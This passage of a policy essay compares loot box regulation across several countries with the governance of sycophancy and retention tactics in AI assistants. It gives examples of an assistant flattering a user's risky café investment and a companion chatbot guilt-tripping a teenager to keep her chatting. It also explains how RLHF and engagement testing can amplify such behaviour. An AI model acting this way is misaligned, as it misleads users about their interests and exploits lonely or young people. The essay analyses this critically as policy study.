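# Lessons from loot box regulation for governing flattery and retention tactics in AI assistants

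## What are loot boxes, and what does an engagement-driven assistant do?

A loot box is a video game purchase whose contents the game picks at random after the player pays. The prize may be a powerful character or a rare costume, but it is usually something common that the player did not want. Governments have been writing rules for loot boxes since 2012. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that converses in ordinary language. A companion chatbot is an assistant designed or marketed as a friend, partner or confidant. Assistants sometimes praise or agree with users more than the facts support, and some try to stop users from leaving. Two European Union proposals of autumn 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, have made it timely to ask whether experience with loot boxes can help in dealing with such assistants.

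Loot boxes and similar chance-based features earned game companies US$23 billion worldwide in 2025, according to S&P data in The Star's *Video games in Europe face new restrictions on age, ‘loot boxes’* (2026). Industry-wide estimates deserve some caution. In *Lex Loot Boxes*, the legal researcher Xiao (2024) found it hard to justify relying on an earlier one because the analytics firm behind it had not disclosed its methods. He preferred company accounts, from which he calculated that Electronic Arts, the publisher of the best-known football games, made about US$1.6 billion from loot boxes in the year to March 2021. This business model is fairly new. Players used to buy a game once, at a known price. Many games are now free to download, which attracts a large audience, and the companies make their money from optional purchases afterwards.

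Under Xiao's definition, something is a loot box if the player spends real money and chance determines what the player gets. Card packs, scratch cards and prize wheels count, as do free boxes that open only with a paid key. So does gacha, the Japanese name for systems in which players pay for repeated random draws of characters or items. Boxes that players can only earn by playing fall outside the definition, although they can still take up a lot of time.

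### One purchase, step by step

*Genshin Impact*, a free fantasy adventure in which players collect a team of heroes, sells loot boxes called "Wishes". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes how they work from start to finish. The complaint gives only the government's side of its case against the game's publisher, which trades as HoYoverse, and alleges that the design misleads players.

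A player sees an advertisement inside the game for a "five-star" hero, the most powerful grade, with a clock counting down to the end of the offer. The player cannot buy the hero outright. Each draw uses one Wish token, which the player gets by exchanging 160 Primogems, a virtual currency. Players earn some Primogems by playing. When these run out, the game prompts the player to buy Genesis Crystals, a second currency that costs real money and converts into Primogems one for one. HoYoverse sells the crystals in six bundles, from 60 for $0.99 to 6,480 for $99.99, so a draw costs between $2 and $3.

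Once the player spends the token, a shooting star crosses the sky and bursts into a colour that shows the grade of the prize, with gold for five stars. A silhouette appears, then the prize itself, with sound effects that build suspense and end with a clink like coins. The prize is usually ordinary. The player can draw again immediately, or pay for ten draws in a row.

None of the six bundles contains a multiple of 160 crystals, the price of one draw. The smallest does not cover a single draw, and the $4.99 bundle of 300 crystals covers one and leaves 140 crystals that are of little use until the player buys more. The practice is common. ICPEN (2025), an international network of consumer protection authorities, checked a sample of games and found that 78% had a virtual currency. Of those, 36% appeared to sell it in bundles that did not match the prices of the most popular items, and only 7%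 let players check how much of it they had spent.

### Prizes that players can sell

A hero in *Genshin Impact* stays in the account of the player who drew it, but players of Valve's shooting game *Counter-Strike* can sell what they win. National Law Review's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes as Illegal Gambling* (2026) describes the system in an analysis of a lawsuit by New York's attorney general. A player buys a key for $2.49 to open a case containing a decorative "skin" for a weapon. Most skins are worth pennies. The rarest kind of item in one of the cases turns up about 0.26% of the time, or once in roughly 385 keys, at a cost of about $960. Players trade skins for store credit on Valve's own marketplace and for cash on outside websites, where one skin sold for more than $1 million.

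In most countries, whether gambling law applies to a loot box depends on whether its prizes have a cash value. But Xiao points out that players sometimes break a game's rules by selling items for real money. This gives a market price to prizes that the designers meant to be worthless outside the game.

### The arithmetic of a 1% item

Suppose each draw gives a 1% chance of the item a player wants, and each draw is independent of the ones before. On average the player will need 100 draws. Many people read this as a promise that 100 draws will do, and it is not one. The chance of missing on a single draw is 0.99, so the chance of still lacking the item after *n* draws is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. At $2.50 a draw:

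| Draws | Chance of still lacking the item | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | $125 |
| 69 | 50% | $172.50 |
| 100 | 37% | $250 |
| 230 | 10% | $575 |
| 459 | 1% | $1,147.50 |

If each draw has a 1% chance of producing the item, half of all players have it by the 69th draw. The average is higher, at 100 draws, because an unlucky minority need far more. More than a third of players still don't have the item after 100 draws, and one in ten still don't have it after about 230. Past failures don't improve the odds, so a player who has missed 200 times has the same 1% chance on the next draw as a beginner.

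Real odds are often worse than 1%. The Department of Justice puts the chance of drawing the hero shown in a *Genshin Impact* advertisement at 0.3% per box, so a player who opens 50 boxes has about a 14% chance of getting that hero.

### Pity timers

Many games limit long runs of failed draws with a "pity timer", a rule that improves the player's odds after repeated failures or guarantees the item after a set number of draws. *Gacha Game* (Gan, 2022) traces the device to the game *Granblue Fantasy* in 2016. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. In *Arknights*, a player who has opened nine boxes without a higher-grade item is guaranteed one in the tenth. Other games give the guarantee only to players who buy ten boxes at once, which rewards the bigger purchase.

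A loot box guarantee can be weaker than it looks. *Genshin Impact* guarantees a five-star hero within 90 draws, but according to the complaint, half the time it is not the advertised hero, and the player may then need up to 90 more draws. Getting the advertised hero can therefore take 180 draws and cost $360 to $540.

Understanding the published odds also takes some calculation, which few players will do. The game's menu gives a base chance of 0.6% per draw for any five-star hero and a "consolidated" chance of 1.6% once the guarantee is included. Gan calculates that if the odds stayed at 0.6%, 58% of players would reach the guarantee. But constant odds with a guarantee at the 90th draw would yield a hero every 70 draws on average, while 1.6% means one every 62 or 63. The odds must therefore start to rise before the 90th draw.

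Gan's economic model suggests that a pity timer can both protect the player and sell more boxes. The model's buyers give too much weight to small probabilities, as people in psychological experiments tend to. A "naive" buyer believes every time that this draw will be the last, then draws again. The seller earns most from this buyer by offering constant odds and no guarantee. A "sophisticated" buyer expects to keep drawing and is deterred by the small risk of an enormous bill, so the seller earns most by capping the bill with a pity timer. The model describes idealised buyers and is not direct evidence of how real players behave, but it explains why a company might introduce a cap without any rule requiring one.

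In a game with a pity timer, a run of losses makes a win more likely. Believing the same of a roulette table is the gambler's fallacy. Xiao and colleagues raise the possibility that players carry the belief over from games with pity timers to casinos or other games, where it is false, though they knew of no research that had tested this. The makers of the card game *Hearthstone* at first kept its pity timer secret, and players found it by analysing large samples of their own purchases.

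### Variable-ratio reinforcement and the slot machine

Psychologists call a reward "reinforcement" when it makes an animal or a person more likely to repeat an action. A café that gives away every tenth coffee rewards its customers on a fixed ratio, because the number of purchases needed is always the same. On a variable ratio, that number changes unpredictably, so any attempt might bring the reward. Loot boxes work this way. *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* notes that slot machines and lotteries do too, and that people on such a schedule learn behaviour quickly, repeat it often and are slow to give it up. The slowness makes sense because someone on a variable ratio cannot tell whether the rewards have ended or the next one is just taking longer, whereas a café customer knows the offer has ended as soon as the tenth coffee is not free.

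Loot boxes are compared to slot machines partly because of this schedule and partly because of their presentation. In both, losses or near-worthless prizes are common and large wins are very rare. *Counter-Strike* shows its result on a spinning wheel, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, objects to its "near-miss" animations, in which the wheel seems to almost stop on a valuable prize. CBS News' *New York AG Letitia James sues video game giant Valve* quotes the description of loot boxes as "quintessential gambling". Unlike a slot machine, which pays out money or nothing, a loot box always contains something. *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses* identifies another key difference, that the contents have value only inside the game. This is true of *Genshin Impact* but not of *Counter-Strike*.

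### Sycophancy and retention tactics

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he will put his savings into a café on a street that already has three, and asks for its honest opinion. The assistant replies, "I love this. Most people only dream about it, and you're actually doing it." When he mentions that his sister has doubts about the rent, it says, "She may just find your courage hard to understand." A sound answer would have asked how much the rent was. Agreement is not sycophantic in itself, and some encouragement would be fair if the street had no café and the rent was low.

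A retention tactic is behaviour that serves to prolong a conversation or bring the user back. For example, a fourteen-year-old girl might tell her companion chatbot that it is late and she is going to bed, and it might answer, "Already? I was about to tell you something I've noticed about you. But fine, I'll just sit here by myself." The reply first offers her a reward for staying, then makes her feel guilty for leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) includes both tactics in its six types of chatbot replies to farewells. Among the six are fear of missing out, "emotional neglect" (the chatbot implies that leaving hurts it), pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as though nobody had said goodbye.

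Milder cases are harder to classify. *AI chatbots want you hooked*, an opinion column in The Star, describes a parent who asked ChatGPT for advice on travelling with a baby. After giving the advice, ChatGPT asked where the family was going, which a friendly stranger might well have asked too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained that the model was following guidelines on showing interest in casual conversation.

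### How such behaviour arises

A company can build a flattering assistant without intending to. Companies commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The company then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers even slightly prefer ones that agree with them, the reward model learns that preference and the final training step amplifies it.

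In an invented example, raters choose the agreeable answer over the frank one 55 times in 100. A standard reward model will score agreeable answers about 0.2 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 55/45. In the usual mathematical form of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of an answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its score and β is a setting that limits how far the assistant may drift from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the frank one by *e*², or about 7.4. An assistant that started out giving the two answers equally often will end up giving the agreeable one 88 times in 100.

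Earlier studies found that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), it often remained unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation or both caused this. The paper traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, and how that reward affects the finished assistant. It proposes a change to training that prevents the increase in agreement while altering the assistant as little as possible.

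Users' own ratings can have a similar effect. In an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It also said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up is feedback of this kind, because the man with the café gives his rating when he reads the reply, long before he learns whether the advice was any good.

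Retention tactics can arise from product testing without anyone writing them. Before a wider release, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and compares versions on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Measuring use is ordinary practice and helps catch models that people dislike. But if a company always keeps the version people talk to longest, and guilt-inducing farewells lengthen conversations, it will end up with a model that uses them, perhaps without any of its staff having read one.

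Some developers deliberately aim for engagement. Artem Rodichev, whose company Ex-Human builds the technology behind several companion products, has said that conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement", and that users spend hours with his chatbots. A designer with that goal can give a character a needy personality or instruct it to discourage users from saying goodbye.

### Why compare the two?

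People compare loot boxes with engagement-driven assistants because in both cases a company may profit from a weakness in its customers. Loot box revenue depends heavily on a few players. Xiao and colleagues cite data from one popular game in China in which the top 1% of spenders accounted for 26.3% of revenue. Some of these players may be rich and enjoy the spending, but a company that depends on them has little reason to check. With assistants, the weakness might be loneliness or a wish for approval. The link to revenue is looser, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays no more for a longer conversation. The company gains only if attachment keeps the user subscribed or the user's attention is valuable to it in some other way.

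Both products also reach minors. Xiao concludes from surveys in several countries that about 20% of children and young adults buy loot boxes. In Northern Ireland, 21.4% of those aged 11 to 16 had paid money for them. Many teenagers use Character.ai, a companion service. Most of those the columnist in The Star interviewed spent several hours a day on it.

A loot box is a separate feature with a price. An inspector can find it in the game, see what it costs and ask for the odds, and the company can remove it and keep the rest of the game. Flattery from an assistant, by contrast, has no price and is spread through ordinary replies, many of them useful. The same sentence of praise can be deserved in one conversation and sycophantic in the next.

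## How did regulators decide whether a loot box is gambling?

Most regulators began by checking loot boxes against the gambling laws they already had. The wording of these laws varies, but they usually define gambling as staking something on an outcome decided by chance in order to win a prize. A paid loot box almost always involves a stake and chance, so the hard question is whether its contents count as a prize, which in most countries means something worth money.

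### A skin and a football card

The owner of a rare *Counter-Strike* skin can sell it for cash. In Ultimate Team, a mode in EA's *FIFA* series, players build a squad from "packs" of random cards and use it in matches. EA's terms of use confine even a star footballer's card to the game and forbid players to exchange it for money.

Denmark's gambling regulator applies the usual test, according to *Navigating the regulatory maze* (2023), a guide to the rules in different countries by the law firm DLA Piper. It treats a loot box as gambling if there is a stake, chance and a prize that players can convert into money. In 2017 it found that the loot boxes in *Star Wars Battlefront II*, a shooting game, fell outside the law because players could not turn the contents into money. It considers that those in *Counter-Strike* fall within the law because players can turn the skins they contain into money.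 By the same reasoning, the football card is not a gambling prize.

France's regulator took a similar line in 2018, as Esports Legal News' *Austrian Supreme Court Declares FIFA Loot Boxes Not Gambling* reports. It considered loot boxes generally not to be gambling, except where players could resell the prizes for real money. Other countries would classify the two prizes differently:

| Country | Resalable skin | Locked football card | Deciding point |
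|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Gambling | Not gambling | Whether the prize converts into money |
| France | Could be gambling | Probably not gambling | Whether players can expect a financial gain |
| Britain | Could be gambling | Not gambling | Whether the prize is "money or money's worth" |
| Belgium | Gambling | Gambling | Any kind of win or loss is enough |
| Netherlands, 2018 | Gambling | Gambling, because the regulator found that players could trade it | Whether players can transfer the prize |
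| Netherlands, since 2022 | Probably not gambling | Not gambling | Whether the loot box is a game in its own right |
| Austria, since December 2025 | Undecided | Not gambling | Whether skill outweighs chance in the game as a whole |

Only a contract stops players from selling the card, and some sell it anyway. Regulators and courts therefore had to decide whether a prize can get a cash value from a market that the company forbids, and they disagreed. Even when prizes are easy to resell, regulators may not act. Xiao (2023), in *Loot Box State of Play 2023*, argues that resalable loot boxes are illegal on a plain reading of most countries' gambling laws, but that most regulators have never enforced those laws against them.

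### Belgium: a win "of any kind"

In November 2017, players protested against the paid loot boxes planned for *Star Wars Battlefront II*, and EA withdrew them shortly before launch. Belgium's Gaming Commission then examined that game and three others. A commission official reported its conclusions in April 2018 in *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018).

Under Belgium's 1999 gambling act, gambling has four elements: a game, a wager, the possibility of winning or losing, and chance. Naessens found that opening the box was itself a game between the player and the manufacturer. Money or purchased virtual currency spent on a box counted as a wager. Points that players could only earn by playing did not.

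The act covers a win "of any kind", so a purely decorative skin could qualify if players valued it. Naessens pointed out that the companies encouraged them to, by colour-coding items for rarity and offering some only for a short time. Developers maintained that the items had no value. Naessens replied that, if so, a player who pays for the box has lost the whole price. *FIFA 18* provided a simpler example of a loss. A buyer could open a pack and find a duplicate of a footballer he already owned, which he could neither keep nor sell for anything worthwhile.

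Chance can be a minor element under the Belgian act. Legislators had dropped an earlier requirement that chance outweigh skill, to avoid arguments about games of skill. EA later won in two other countries because the judges regarded Ultimate Team as a game of skill, but that reasoning would probably not have helped the company in Belgium.

Naessens concluded that the paid loot boxes in *Overwatch*, *FIFA 18* and *Counter-Strike* were illegal gambling. *Battlefront II* still had loot boxes, but players could now buy them only with credits earned in the game, so there was no wager and no offence. Companies that kept selling paid loot boxes risked fines of up to €800,000, and the people responsible risked up to five years in prison. The penalties could double if the player was under 18.

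EA stopped selling *FIFA* points in Belgium in January 2019, though it said it disagreed with the authorities' reading of the law. Loot boxes remained on sale there in many other games. In a 2025 case before an Antwerp court, a player who had spent €67,813 on loot boxes in a mobile game sued Apple for hosting the game. The court found that Apple might have broken gambling law and referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Esports Legal News reports that Apple settled, and the referral was withdrawn before the EU judges could rule.

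### The Netherlands: is a pack a game?

The Netherlands Gaming Authority's *Study into loot boxes* (2018), published in the same month as Belgium's findings, examined ten games that were popular on a video-streaming platform. It found the loot boxes in four of them unlawful because players could transfer the contents, which gave the contents a market value. The four games were *FIFA 18*, *Dota 2*, *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* and *Rocket League*, according to Esports Legal News. Some companies had argued that a box that always contains something cannot be a gamble. The authority replied that the real winner is the player who gets the valuable item.

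The publishers of three of the games agreed to change them, but EA refused (PC Gamer, *Electronic Arts gets $11M loot box fine overturned*). In October 2019 the Dutch regulator found that the packs in *FIFA 19* were an unlicensed game of chance (Kansspelautoriteit, 2019). It threatened two EA companies with weekly penalties that could reach €10 million in total.

A court in The Hague upheld the regulator's position in 2020. According to AKD's *Loot boxes are legal in the Netherlands* (2022), the judges treated the packs as a stand-alone game of chance because players could open them without playing a football match. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, overturned the ruling on 9 March 2022. It held that the regulator should first have established whether the packs were a separate game, and that this depended on how most people played.

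Most players opened packs to build a squad for matches. They earned 92% of packs through play and bought the rest, and black-market sales mostly involved whole accounts rather than single cards. The Council of State concluded that packs were part of Ultimate Team, which was a game of skill. The regulator lost the case because it had never argued that *FIFA* as a whole was gambling.

This approach has some merit, because many games of skill contain random steps, and a regulator free to isolate any one of them could call almost any game gambling. But Xiao and Declerck (2023), in *Paid video game loot boxes are not gambling*, object that the court ignored the minority of players who are vulnerable and spend heavily. Loot box revenue depends on a few big spenders, and a court that looks only at typical players will miss them. The 92% figure has the same fault, because the regulator was concerned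 with the packs that people paid for. Xiao concludes that nearly all loot boxes are now lawful under Dutch gambling law.

### Britain: money's worth

Under Britain's Gambling Act 2005, a loot box counts as gambling only if the prize is "money or money's worth". The Gambling Commission concluded that loot boxes generally fell outside the act because players cannot usually cash out what they win.

The European games industry takes a similar view. The trade body Video Games Europe maintains in its *Statement on the Dutch Council of State's decision* (2022) that a loot box is not gambling if its contents stay within the game and the company does not enable players to cash out. On this view, a company is not a gambling operator just because some customers sell items against its rules.

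Two parliamentary committees disagreed with the British position. In 2019 a House of Commons committee concluded that people who buy loot boxes are playing a game of chance for money's worth. In 2020 a House of Lords committee argued that ministers should regulate whatever "looks like gambling and feels like gambling". Esports Legal News reports that the government declined to extend the Gambling Act to loot boxes in July 2022 and left the industry to regulate itself. The government cited a lack of evidence that loot boxes cause gambling harm and a risk of unintended consequences.

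### Austria: the whole game again

Austrian courts disagreed for almost three years. In February 2023 the district court in Hermagor ordered Sony to refund €338.26 to a player who had bought *FIFA* packs through its store. The court held that the cards in the packs were a financial benefit because players could trade them on a secondary market. In November 2023 a Vienna court took the opposite view. It did not count the possible proceeds as a benefit because EA's terms prohibited such sales. It also noted that a pack cost only about €6, and that Austrian law exempts games played for small sums to pass the time. Xiao, who obtained copies of the judgments, thought in 2023 that later cases could go either way.

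Austria's Supreme Court gave its first ruling on 18 December 2025, upholding the dismissal of a claim by a player who had spent about €20,000. Austrian law defines gambling as a game whose outcome depends wholly or mainly on chance. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court Shifts the Playing Field* (2026), the judges held that they had to assess the Ultimate Team mode as a whole because packs have no purpose outside it. They found that success in the mode depends mainly on tactics and controller skill, and that an experienced player can stay competitive with an average squad. They treated unofficial resale as irrelevant because it takes place outside the game and against its terms.

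Austria's OGH ruled on the subject again on 28 January (OGH, 2026). On 20 February, it rejected the appeal of a player who wanted back the €17,289.04 he had spent on points (OGH, 2026). The judges explained that once skill predominates, it no longer matters whether the cards are worth anything, so they did not have to decide whether EA's ban on transferring cards was valid. In Denmark and Britain, the question of cash value had decided the matter.

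These rulings concern *FIFA* packs, and the court did not hold that loot boxes can never be gambling. Petschinka and Terharen (2026), in *Lootboxen*, note that the Austrian government has promised new rules to protect young people but has produced nothing concrete. In the same issue of their law journal, another commentator, Aichmayr, proposes asking of other games whether the market price of the contents depends on their rarity and whether the publisher tolerates or deliberately encourages resale.

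### Brazil and New York

By contrast, a Brazilian court recently ordered the American publisher Activision Blizzard to pay about US$3.5 million for selling loot boxes to minors in *Hearthstone*, *Overwatch* and *Call of Duty*, according to PC Games' *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026). Other judgments in the same litigation went against Riot Games, Tencent, Apple and Microsoft.

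ANCED, a children's rights organisation, had brought the case in 2021. It argued that loot boxes were disguised gambling aimed at children, and pointed to their coloured lights, limited-time events and random results. The court found that the boxes were gambling for minors. It ordered the companies to:

- show a warning and the exact odds on the purchase screen;
- check ages while collecting as little data as possible;
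- refund parents whose children had bought loot boxes without permission.

The case was civil, and the court stressed that it was not prosecuting anyone for illegal gambling. The companies could still appeal when PC Games reported the ruling on 30 June 2026. The ruling may have surprised some lawyers, since DLA Piper, which represented one of the platforms in the litigation, had written in 2023 that Brazilian law made it difficult to treat loot boxes as games of chance.

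The New York attorney general's gambling suit against Valve differs from the European cases against EA because Valve itself runs a marketplace for its prizes, so it would find it hard to argue that the prizes are worth nothing. Valve could still point to the Dutch and Austrian rulings and argue that *Counter-Strike* as a whole is a game of skill, though neither ruling binds an American court. But opening a case is harder to describe as part of the contest than opening a *FIFA* pack, because a footballer from a pack can help win a match, while a skin is decoration.

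### A ban or nothing

If a loot box counts as gambling, the company commits an offence by selling it without a licence and generally may not sell it to minors. In Belgium, the minimum age for casino games is 21. The sales contracts may also be void. Aichmayr notes that players in Austria have 30 years to reclaim money staked on unlawful gambling, which would include money spent on loot boxes that companies have already removed.

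The Dutch and Belgian regulators had no power to license loot boxes, and Finnish law does not allow private companies to run lotteries for profit, so a finding that a loot box was gambling amounted to a ban. Gambling law imposed no duties on other loot boxes, not even an age check or a notice of the odds. Naessens had recommended a compromise, with special permits for video games, published odds and a cap on spending. Belgium had not put these ideas into law by July 2023. Its regulator suggested in 2022 that licensing some loot boxes might be more practical than trying to ban them all.

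Regulators' findings that loot boxes were illegal gambling did not always lead to enforcement. Finland's gambling regulator concluded in 2018 that *Counter-Strike* loot boxes were an illegal lottery. Xiao reports that prosecutors then found they could not act, because Valve had run the game from the United States and the maximum sentence for the offence, six months in prison, was too short to give Finland jurisdiction over acts committed abroad.

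Gambling law is attractive because it already exists, so regulators don't have to wait for new legislation. Belgium's regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal only about five months after the *Battlefront II* protests. The threat of penalties also had some effect, since EA withdrew its points from Belgium and three other publishers changed their games in the Netherlands. Gambling regulators also have relevant experience. The Dutch authority already had a tool for scoring how addictive a form of gambling is likely to be, and applied it to all ten games in its study.

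The approach had a serious weakness, because a game could pose a risk of addiction and still be lawful. On average, the loot boxes carried a moderate to high risk. The worst were comparable to blackjack or roulette and the mildest to small-scale bingo, although the Netherlands Gaming Authority advised caution because it had designed the tool for games with cash prizes. The legal line partly matched the risk, as jackpots and near misses appeared only in games with transferable prizes. But one of the unlawful games scored zero for sound and visual effects, while three of the lawful ones scored the maximum of ten. All ten games got the top score for letting players continue without a break. The authority acknowledged that the six lawful games were at odds with the aim of preventing addiction, but it had no power to act against them.

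The definition of gambling depends on the form of a transaction, which may not be what causes the harm. Under a cash-value test, a company can make its loot boxes lawful by blocking resale, while keeping the same prices, odds and animations. Fachstelle Glücksspielsucht, an Austrian centre for gambling addiction, made a related complaint about the *FIFA* judgment in its *Stellungnahme zum OGH-Urteil 6 Ob 228/24h*, citing studies that link loot boxes with excessive spending and addictive behaviour. A broad definition can cover too much. Belgium's regulator accepted in 2022 that random packs of physical trading cards, which shops have sold to children for decades, were illegal gambling too. No version of the test would cover a flattering assistant, because a person who asks it for advice stakes nothing on the reply.

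## What did regulators require without calling loot boxes gambling?

Most loot boxes fall outside gambling law, so most of the rules that apply to them come from consumer protection, child protection or the games industry. These rules usually forbid a particular way of selling loot boxes, make companies publish the odds, or raise the game's age rating. Few take loot boxes off the market. Regulators who use these rules can avoid arguing over whether a virtual item, such as a digital footballer, is worth money, although they still have other things to prove.

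### Japan's ban on a single design

In 2012 many Japanese mobile games ran a scheme called "complete gacha". Players paid for random draws, and those who completed a specified set of items received a rare extra item.

Completing such a set costs more than a player would expect from the early draws. Suppose it has ten cards, all equally likely, at ¥300 a draw. The first draw always produces a new card, but the last card takes ten draws on average because each draw has only a one-in-ten chance of producing it. The whole set takes about 29 draws on average and costs about ¥8,800, but the first five cards take only six or seven draws, or about ¥2,000. A player with half the set therefore still has more than three-quarters of the cost to come. If the company lowers one card's chance to 1%, the average for the whole set rises above 100 draws.

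On 18 May 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that complete gacha broke a 1962 law on promotional gifts, the Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations. A notice under that law bans "card matching", which means rewarding customers for collecting a particular combination of different cards or symbols. The ban applies however little the reward is worth.

The agency reasoned that the cards were the product and the extra item was a gift that came with the purchase. It left ordinary gacha alone because the random item in an ordinary draw is what the player has paid for, not a gift. To act against a company, the agency had to show only that the game rewarded players for completing a set, not that the odds were unfair or that anyone had been harmed. The ban protected adults as well as children.

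A newspaper reported on 5 May that a ban was coming, and shares in the two largest mobile game platforms, GREE and DeNA, fell by about a fifth on the next trading day. Within days, and before the agency had formally announced its position, six platform companies promised to end the practice.

Game companies kept random draws but dropped the reward for completing a set. Some games offered "box gacha", in which every draw removes an item from a finite box, so a player who keeps drawing eventually gets everything. Others used "step-up gacha", which improves the terms with each purchase. Trade associations also wrote voluntary guidelines. Under the Japan Online Game Association's 2016 version, a company could either publish the odds or keep the expected cost of a rare item under ¥50,000 and display the estimate if it exceeded that limit. Because that cost is an average, more than a third of players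 could still pay more.

### Publishing the odds in China and South Korea

China was the first country to require companies by law to disclose loot box odds. Under a Ministry of Culture notice that took effect on 1 May 2017, companies had to publish the name, properties, quantity and odds of every item that players could draw at random or make by combining other items. They could do this on the game's official website or on the page where players draw. They also had to publish the results of players' draws and keep the records for at least 90 days, so that inspectors could compare the published odds with the real ones.

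Besides disclosure, the notice required companies to offer another way to get the same items, such as buying them outright. It also banned them from charging money or virtual currency directly for a random draw. Read literally, that clause would have ended paid loot boxes in China, but they remained on sale.

The notice did not settle how prominently companies had to display the odds, and the way odds are presented can mislead players. Suppose a game gives a 3% chance of "a five-star hero" and has 30 such heroes, all equally likely, so the chance of getting any particular one is 0.1%. A player who wants a specific hero needs 1,000 draws on average, but would expect to need about 33 if they took the published 3% as the chance of getting that hero.

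South Korea relied on voluntary disclosure until 22 March 2024, when amendments to its Game Industry Promotion Act took effect. The rules define random items to include loot boxes, as well as paid attempts to strengthen a sword or combine two items into a better one when chance decides the result. Companies must give the odds as percentages in the game and on its website, and their advertisements must mention that the game contains random items. Very small companies are exempt.

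A case against Nexon, one of the country's largest game companies, showed why players wanted a law. Players of its game *MapleStory* bought "cubes" that randomly reset the properties of their equipment. In January 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon ₩11.6 billion. It found that the company had secretly lowered the odds of the most popular properties and cut the odds of some combinations to zero, so some players had been paying for a result they could not get. Under the e-commerce law it used, the commission had to establish what Nexon had done inside its software and that this had misled customers.

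The 2024 rules make it easier to act when a company doesn't publish its odds. An official can see that the odds are missing by opening the game, and the government can order the company to publish them. Anyone who ignores the order risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ₩20 million. False odds are much harder to detect from outside. If a company advertises a 1% chance but the true figure is 0.5%, an inspector who buys 1,000 draws should expect about five wins instead of ten, but luck can easily shift either number by three or more. At $2.50 a draw, that test costs $2,500 and doesn't give a clear answer. With 10,000 draws, the expected totals are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart, but the test costs $25,000 for a single item.

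China's record-keeping duty is valuable because access to the company's own records removes this problem. In South Korea, since August 2025, players who lose money because of missing or false odds can claim damages, and the company has to prove that it was not at fault. If it acted deliberately, a court can award up to three times the loss.

### Age ratings in Australia and Europe

Age ratings label games that contain loot boxes without changing the loot boxes themselves. Since 22 September 2024, newly classified games in Australia that sell chance-based items have been rated at least M, for "Mature". An M rating means a game is not recommended for children under 15, according to Osborne Clarke's *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe* (2026). The rating is only advice, so a shop may sell an M-rated game to a ten-year-old. Games that simulate gambling are rated R18+, which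 makes it illegal to sell them to minors. Oddly, a casino game played with imaginary chips therefore faces a stricter rule than a game that sells random prizes for real money.

PEGI, the rating system of 38 European countries, had required games to disclose paid random items since 2020. The disclosure did not affect the age rating, so a football game with card packs could still carry a 3, the lowest rating. This changed in June 2026. PEGI (2026) now sets minimum ratings for several features of newly submitted games:

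| Feature | Minimum rating |
|---|---|
| Daily quests, log-in rewards and streaks | 7 |
| Loss of content or status for players who stay away | 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on |
| Loot boxes, card packs, gacha and other paid random items | 16 |
| Chat without any way to block or report other players | 18 |

The publisher fills in a questionnaire about the game, and PEGI's administrators assign the rating. For console games, they also play the game before deciding. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European child-safety organisations, the number of ratings has risen from about 1,500 a year to about 1,500 a day. Many online stores therefore use an automated questionnaire run by IARC, an international coalition of rating bodies.

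PEGI only has to establish that a player can pay for something with a chance-based outcome. The academics it consulted noted that there was no hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI still chose an age rating of 16. A rating body can do this more easily than a court because it advises parents and does not have to find anyone guilty of an offence.

### Ratings for features that cost nothing

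Two of PEGI's new criteria cover features that involve no payment but give players a reason to return at set times, which PEGI calls "play-by-appointment". A game that gives players a coin for each daily visit gets a rating of at least 7. A game in which the player's village falls into ruin after a missed day gets at least a 12. PEGI compared daily rewards to a television episode that ends on a cliffhanger, but saw the loss of something already earned as a punishment that young children do not understand.

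PEGI found it hard to define addictive design, since a child who plays every day may have a problem or may simply love the game. Its criteria instead describe what the game does to a player who stays away, so an administrator can apply them without evidence that any child has played too much. Some cases will still be difficult. Osborne Clarke mentions games that rank players against each other, where anyone who takes a week off may drop down the table, and games in which resources stop accumulating until the player collects them.

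Experience in Germany gives little reason to expect that companies will change their designs to get lower ratings, as PEGI had hoped. The German rating body, USK, introduced similar criteria in 2023. USK's managing director, quoted by the law firm Bird & Bird, said that at least one of the criteria had applied to about 30% of games submitted since then, and that about a third of those games had received a higher rating as a result. The criteria therefore raised the rating of roughly one game in ten. Yet in two years only one game had earned a lower rating by keeping spending off until a parent allowed it, according to the briefing notes. Most companies evidently accepted the higher rating rather than lose sales.

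### Older games, and stores outside the system

New rating criteria that apply only to new games do little if the most popular games are already on sale. PEGI at first applied its changes only to new submissions, but in October 2026 it also began raising the ratings of digital-only games that were already out (Steininger, *Paid Random Items*, 2026). *Pokémon Go*'s rating rose to 16 (VGC, *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16*, 2026).

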